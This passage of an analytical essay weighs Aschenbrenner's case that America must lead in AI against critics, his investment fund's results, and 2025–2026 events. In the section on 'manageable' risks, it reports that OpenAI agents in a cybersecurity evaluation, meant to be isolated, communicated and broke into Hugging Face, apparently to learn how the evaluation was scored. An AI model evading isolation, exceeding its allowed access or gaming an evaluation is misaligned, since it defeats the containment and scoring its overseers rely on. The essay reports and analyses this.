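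His answer to "America must lead" draws on power transition theory, which holds that war is most likely when a rising power challenges the dominant one. He infers that a larger American lead may provoke stronger resistance, though he notes that scholars still disagree about whether the world is most stable with one, two or several great powers. The point is awkward for a position called realism, because realists in international relations generally expect states to combine against a dominant power. Kunadu remarked that a consistent realist who believed in superintelligence would expect such resistance on an unprecedented scale, and not only from China.

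He also doubted that the lead would last. If there is no sharp boundary between very capable AI and superintelligence, a country slightly behind will still have dangerous systems, and America may have only the threat of force to restrain it. Aschenbrenner offers nuclear weapons as a precedent, since America used its strength to support a non-proliferation regime, and he calls this "the only path that's been shown to work". Kunadu replies that the world was partly lucky. He supposes a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, which over a century gives

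1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

If the risk of disaster were, for example, 1 per cent a year, the chance of getting through 45 years unharmed would still be about 64 per cent, so surviving the Cold War doesn't show that the strategy was safe.

Kunadu doubts that superintelligence would be decisive, but Katzke and Futerman assume that it would, and argue that this makes racing self-defeating. If an American system could cancel China's nuclear deterrent, China would have a strong motive to attack the project before it was finished. They see three ways America might avoid an attack, all bad. China might not realise what is coming, but then America has nobody to race. America might hide the project, but its size and demand for electricity make that unlikely. Or China might expect to win, but then the race is too close for a lead to provide any safety. If the project's security is weak, China can keep up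 by theft, but strengthening it would leave China with only force. Even a clean victory might not save liberty, since the few people in control of the system would have the same advantage over other Americans that America had over China.

They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back so long as the other does. Their illustrative payoffs, read in line with their description, are 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let *p* be the probability, in American eyes, that China holds back. Holding back is then the better choice for America if

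10*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*), which means *p* > 1/9

A little trust is enough here because winning alone is worth only 2. If it were worth 9, *p* would have to be above one half, and if it were worth more than 10, each country would do better to race whatever the other did, which is the prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman set the value low because they expect a winner to face war, loss of control or the end of its own democracy. A government with more faith in its alignment researchers would set it higher, so this dispute too depends largely on alignment.

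These critics propose an agreement with inspections, and they say a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. That is hard to accept, because the companies most likely to build superintelligence train general-purpose commercial models on the same clusters.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, accept the first tenet almost word for word. Like Aschenbrenner, they reject a moratorium, because armies want the capabilities it would forbid and nobody could verify compliance. But they also reject a bid for monopoly, arguing that satellites would spot an American crash programme and China would not wait for it to succeed. They propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each power warns the others that it will sabotage any attempt at dominance, by hacking if possible and by attacking data centres if necessary.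 They think this roughly describes the current situation. Aschenbrenner treats a rival's ability to sabotage American data centres as a danger to guard against, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues rely on it as a deterrent. They would make data centres more transparent and put them far from cities.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents this kind of deterrence as promising but warns that it risks military escalation and would probably slow AI without stopping it for good. If projects became resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which the paper calls "a dangerously unstable situation". The laboratory security Aschenbrenner wants would make that situation more likely.

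These critics can't all be right. If superintelligence gives no decisive advantage, as Kunadu suspects, China has much less reason to bomb anything, although governments do act on mistaken fears. Aschenbrenner's best reply is that the alternative to an American lead may be a close race or a Chinese lead, rather than a stable balance. The critics give reasons to hope for something better, but Kunadu concedes that norms and gradual measures may come too late.

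### The insiders and the fund

Some readers objected less to Aschenbrenner's conclusions than to the way he asks people to accept them. If only a few hundred people understand what is coming, he can attribute any disagreement to a lack of understanding. One critic who shared much of his forecast complained that the series kept hinting at an inner circle whose members had bought chip stocks early and would one day work on The Project. One such hint appears in the closing chapter of *Situational Awareness*, where Aschenbrenner remarks that "going all-in leveraged long Nvidia in early 2023 has been great". Neither a profitable bet on chips nor the insiders' forecasting record is evidence about Chinese strategy.

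Yudkowsky's account of an earlier conversation, which Bensinger passed on, makes the appeal to insiders look even weaker. Aschenbrenner had asked him whether he had changed his forecast because people at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work, had longer timelines. Yudkowsky said no, and Aschenbrenner reportedly reacted with strong disgust. This is only Yudkowsky's side of the story, but at least one prominent forecaster at the foundation later moved to much shorter timelines, and so did Aschenbrenner. These shifts show how quickly the view of a well-informed circle can go out of date.

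Aschenbrenner launched an investment fund alongside the series, which led some readers to suspect a financial motive. Investors who believed him might give him money to manage, and if they also bought the shares he held, the price would rise. One commenter thought this was reason enough to ignore him. A second commenter replied by citing another of Mowshowitz's posts, which reported that OpenAI had dismissed Aschenbrenner just before he would have received equity worth close to $1 million. The company offered him the equity if he signed its exit documents, and he refused. Mowshowitz himself replied only that his private exchanges with Aschenbrenner had convinced him that Aschenbrenner was not just out to make money. Another defender pointed out that people would doubt a man who forecast all this and did not invest in it.

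The refusal is good evidence that he would give up money to stay free to speak, but poor evidence of how he would be influenced by a fund that might earn him far more than $1 million. All these replies also concern his sincerity, and even a sincere forecaster has less reason to look for mistakes in a forecast his income depends on. This matters little for the trends in computing power, which anyone can check, but more for claims that readers must take on his word, such as the convergence of "the smartest people in the space" and the few hundred who understand.

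## How the chapter's claims compare with events, 2025 to December 2026

Aschenbrenner's chapter mixes forecasts with advice, and the events of 2025 and 2026 are much better evidence about the forecasts than about the advice. If Washington comes to treat AI as a weapon, he predicted well, but Washington may still be making a mistake. Judging the advice would also require knowing what would have happened if governments had ignored it.

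### The timetable

All three tenets assume that superintelligence is coming soon, so a stall in AI progress would have made them irrelevant, but progress did not stall. An audit from June 2025 found that computing power and algorithms were each improving by about half an order of magnitude a year, as Aschenbrenner had assumed, though individual models were well above or below the trend. Total investment and chip production matched his forecast. The largest single cluster was smaller than he had expected, and revenue was several months behind his forecast.

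*How did Leopold do?* (March 2026) found that investment and algorithmic efficiency were ahead of his forecast and that benchmark results were about level with it. The "drop-in coworker" he had described did not yet exist. A third scorecard, from mid-2026, counted three predictions as on track, one as wrong and four as undecided. Anthropic's model Claude did the substantive analysis for the March evaluation, whose human author mainly supplied prompts and worked on the presentation. Claude also helped substantially with the research and drafting of the mid-2026 scorecard.

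These verdicts also go out of date quickly. The March evaluation marked Aschenbrenner down on revenue because he had forecast $100 billion a year by mid-2026 and the best figure it had was $60 billion. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), counted $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic together by July. The wider economy has changed much less. Aschenbrenner has predicted growth of more than 10 per cent, but a New Yorker profile of him, cited by Lutz (2026) in *A 25-year-old AI investor lost $30 billion betting on AI*, puts American output growth this year at about 3 per cent.

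It is still unclear whether AI will be able to do an AI researcher's job by the end of 2027. Aschenbrenner argued in a letter to his fund's investors, dated November 24, 2026, that AI is already speeding up its own development. 晓静 (2026) reports his evidence in *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信*, an article for the technology news service of the Chinese company Tencent. At Anthropic, AI agents work 19 hours for every hour a human researcher works. OpenAI's research staff get about eight days of agent work for each human day, up from 0.7 in May 2025. An hour of an agent's work may be worth much less than an hour of a person's, so these figures are better evidence of heavy use than of faster progress.

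He estimates that algorithms now improve two to three times as fast as they used to. If hardware keeps its old pace of half an order a year, the total is

(2 × 0.5) + 0.5 = 1.5 orders a year

(3 × 0.5) + 0.5 = 2 orders a year

The old total was one order of magnitude a year, so overall progress is 1.5 to 2 times as fast, which is the range he gives. Using Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI assistance. The fund's model has a median forecast of three years' progress in 2027. By the same calculation, algorithms would have to improve five times as fast as before.

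His predictions go beyond this evidence. He expects Claude to automate half of Anthropic's research and development by June 2027 and 95 per cent by November 2027, with full superintelligence in 2028. 凤凰网's *巨亏65%后，“AI股神”发167页信押注2028超级智能与万亿AI收入* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, points out that he admits in a note to the letter that he assumed the curve behind the automation dates rather than fitting it to data.

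### National security

If officials used national-security powers over commercial models, that would fit the first tenet. It would count against the tenet if they had left AI to ordinary consumer and competition law. The Project is a stricter test because the government would have to direct the research itself.

In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made an argument very close to Aschenbrenner's about military advantage. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he argued that DeepSeek's cheap models were no reason to drop American restrictions on chip sales. By his account they performed about as well as American models seven to ten months older, at a cost roughly in line with the usual decline in costs. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything in 2026 or 2027, and thought it would take millions of chips to make. In his view, if China could not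 get the chips, America and its allies would have such AI to themselves for a time, and might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. But Amodei asked only for export controls, and his company benefits when Chinese competitors can't buy chips.

Seventeen months later, Washington used export controls against Amodei's own company. A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and it explicitly did not require licenses. But on June 12 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) treats the result as licensing in practice.

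The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29, was milder, with only voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on December 3 that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so the accord's name is poor evidence that officials expect superintelligence in Aschenbrenner's sense.

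In early December the government came closer to intervening in research. According to Digg, the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. Their joint statement of December 5 announced no pause, though they said they had restricted access to the findings. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that federal agencies and eight technology companies were urging everyone to move quickly to encryption that can withstand quantum computers.

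All this is well short of The Project. By December 2026 the US government could delay a release and ask a laboratory to stop a line of research, but it did not own the models, choose the research or make the laboratories work together. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. A public listing seems at odds with a national programme, though Boeing, which Aschenbrenner used as a comparison, is also listed. In March, before the June order, *How did Leopold do?* found that the government's response was behind his forecast. The gap has narrowed since, and he gave the government until 2027 or 2028.

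Whether Washington acted wisely is harder to judge. Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites’ Impunity* (2026) argues that Silicon Valley uses the contest with China to resist attempts to limit its power. That may describe the industry's lobbying, but in June the government cited national security as its reason for overruling a company.

The cryptography findings are probably the strongest support for the first two tenets. Mowshowitz, who had criticised the series, wrote that such unexpected abilities could have terrifying consequences, especially if closed American models did not have a large lead. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favoured careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories.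 If she is right, secrecy can still give people time to replace the weak encryption, but perhaps not much.

A security strategy also does not have to commit the country to a race. *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) describes a strategy called "Freedom of Action", proposed by RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government. RAND wants America to secure an advantage over its rivals but, because so much is unknown, also to fund tools now that could verify a future agreement. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, would rely almost entirely on keeping America's lead.

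### The American lead

America was still ahead in AI in December 2026. Whether that lead could give America time to work on safety depends on how long it is and how easily rivals can copy what America builds.

Aschenbrenner expected open models, whose weights anyone can download, to fade as the leading laboratories kept their methods secret. *How did Leopold do?* lists this prediction among his misses, along with his failure to foresee independent Chinese innovation. The mid-2026 scorecard placed two Chinese open models, DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max, three to six months behind the best closed ones and called the prediction his one clear error. Some readers thought this verdict was harsh because the best models are still closed and investors expect them to stay ahead.

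Suppose America stopped for six months to check its systems, as in Aschenbrenner's example, and China carried on:

3 − 6 = −3 months

6 − 6 = 0 months

America would give up its whole lead, and might fall behind. Its real position is probably somewhat better, because its laboratories have stronger models than they release. Much also depends on how Chinese developers keep up. If they relied on distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of better American ones, they would slow down when America did. But DeepSeek has also made real advances in model design, and those would continue.

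Theft could shorten the lead further. In *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, Harjas (2026) recounts how Hacktron, a security start-up, broke into OpenAI in July 2026 by taking over two employees' accounts. A state's intelligence service could presumably do at least as well. Harjas concludes that America should not let its labs push ahead until they are secure. Aschenbrenner also criticized the labs' security in 2024, but he wanted them to improve it while they raced.

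China may not be racing to build superintelligence. One reader of *How did Leopold do?* argued that Chinese spending on AI is tiny compared with America's, and that Beijing was discouraging its companies from buying Nvidia's H200 chips in order to help Huawei. A government that expected superintelligence within a few years would be unlikely to discourage those purchases.

The Gulf agreements went against the chapter's advice to keep the main computing clusters out of the Middle East. Aschenbrenner correctly predicted that the Gulf states would want such clusters, but the US government decided to help them. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*, from the same month, describes a one-gigawatt cluster there, which the Emirati company G42 would build and OpenAI and Oracle would operate. Having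 American operators gives Washington some control over who uses the chips, but it would not stop the host government from seizing the site.

Many people who share Aschenbrenner's sense of urgency have moved away from his position on China. In November 2026, Dwarkesh Patel recorded a podcast discussion between Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo thought an intelligence explosion that makes AI more competent than any human expert was more likely than not before 2029, while Erdil put the chance at about 20 per cent. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that they nevertheless agreed that America should stop antagonising China if superintelligence will require a global treaty. Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal only once America is clearly winning. Kokotajlo and Erdil's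 agreement is conditional, and it doesn't show that an earlier deal is available.

Aschenbrenner expected Chinese leaders to respond to superintelligence by racing for it, but there are some signs that they might also worry about its dangers. jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that President Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on November 19 and said the next day that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. China's own account of the meeting gives little detail. Four days before Trump spoke, the Communist Party's leading theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI in an intelligence explosion could develop its own goals and threaten human survival, which is the doomers' main worry. The article did not call for slowing down, and it may express only the journal's view.

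### "Manageable" risks

An accident would not by itself disprove Aschenbrenner's claim that the dangers are "manageable", because he expected researchers to learn from the failures of weaker systems before building stronger ones. It would count against the claim if developers noticed failures late or if the precautions he recommends did not work.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated independently and published its account in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how OpenAI scored the evaluation.

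Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post for the first anniversary of the book of that name, date the trouble to May, when agents first got loose inside OpenAI. They say that the company did not give even a partial account until the end of July, and that METR's report showed the situation was much worse than that account suggested. All three are critics who expect AI to kill everyone, but the delay they describe can be checked against the dates.

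The incident partly supports "manageable", since it was not a catastrophe and outsiders could study it afterwards. But Aschenbrenner's alignment chapter relies on isolated machines to contain the first superhuman systems, and here isolation failed to contain agents well below that level. The company also took two months to understand its agents, which is a long time if human-level AI becomes vastly superhuman in under a year, as he expects.

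### The few hundred

Insiders forecast AI better than other people did, as they should have if they understood it better. Todd's October 2026 review scored 18 months of predictions. The public and superforecasters, who have strong records on general questions, missed by the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annual revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed that figure by July. Todd expected faster progress than most, but he predicted that models would score only 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. They reached 94 per cent by September.

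This vindicates the chapter's "what if we're right?" on the pace of AI, though Todd scored benchmarks and revenue, and company leaders can affect their companies' revenue.

The claim that the smartest insiders had "converged" on AGI realism looks weaker than it did in 2024. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the two companies of gambling with people's lives. In a reply reproduced in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. In November, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Paul Christiano thought AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause until alignment and security were much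 better. The chapter treats calls for a pause as a sign that someone has lost touch with the technology, which is hard to say of Christiano, who helped develop RLHF.

Decisions about AI now involve far more people than the chapter's "few hundred", even if most of them understand it less well. The Commerce Department took two models away from Anthropic regardless of what the company's staff thought, and Coxon's resignation message had 170 million views. Insiders do still have influence. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a commentator's newsletter, argues that essays by the heads of the American laboratories are shaping US policy.

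### The fund and his present views

The results of Aschenbrenner's fund seemed to support his judgement, except in July 2026. *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value* (Stanciuc, 2026) says that the fund started with about $225 million and bought shares in companies that supply AI developers with data centres, memory chips and electricity. According to the New Yorker, as cited by Lutz, it reported returns of more than 1,000 per cent from late 2024 to mid-2026. When AI shares fell in July, the fund, which had borrowed heavily, had to sell most of its public holdings to the investment firm Citadel at a discount. It lost 67 per cent that month, or about $30 billion.

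Dina (2026), in *After a 65% loss, Aschenbrenner bets on Anthropic and against Nvidia*, reports that the fund lost 65 per cent over the third quarter but was still up 88.5 per cent for the year through September. The gain in the first half of the year must therefore have been

1.885 ÷ 0.35 − 1 ≈ 4.39, or 439 per cent

Borrowing explains much of both figures. Stanciuc puts the leverage at roughly four to one, meaning the fund held about $4 of shares for each $1 of investors' money. At that ratio, a fall of only about 17 per cent in the shares would produce a 67 per cent loss (0.67 ÷ 4), ignoring the discount and any changes in borrowing. The collapse shows bad risk management but isn't evidence that AI had stalled. OpenAI and Anthropic were passing $100 billion in revenue at about the same time.

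The gains are weak evidence for the chapter too. They suggest that investors had underestimated demand for computing power, which supports the series' forecast of spending, but they do not show whether China would keep a treaty or whether an American lead makes anyone safer. There is also a selection effect, because a fund that made the same bets a year too early would have lost money and attracted much less attention.

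Aschenbrenner has since stopped borrowing, though he may borrow again at lower levels. He told his investors, "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never," a rule that a doomer would want applied to AI as well.

Aschenbrenner's forecast has hardly changed. In 2024 he already expected AGI by 2027 and an explosive year or so after it, though the press presented superintelligence in 2028 as a bold new claim. His political emphasis has shifted somewhat. Lutz reports that he expects swarms of AI agents to give enormous power to the few people who direct them. He admires Edmund Burke, who predicted that a military strongman would end the French Revolution, and he fears that AI could lead to something similar. In 2024 his main example of an AI dictatorship was Chinese, and although he also thought no chief executive should control superintelligence, he counted on a few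 hundred insiders to behave well. An American victory would not remove the danger of strongmen or small groups with too much power, but he has not, in these remarks, withdrawn the claim that America must lead.
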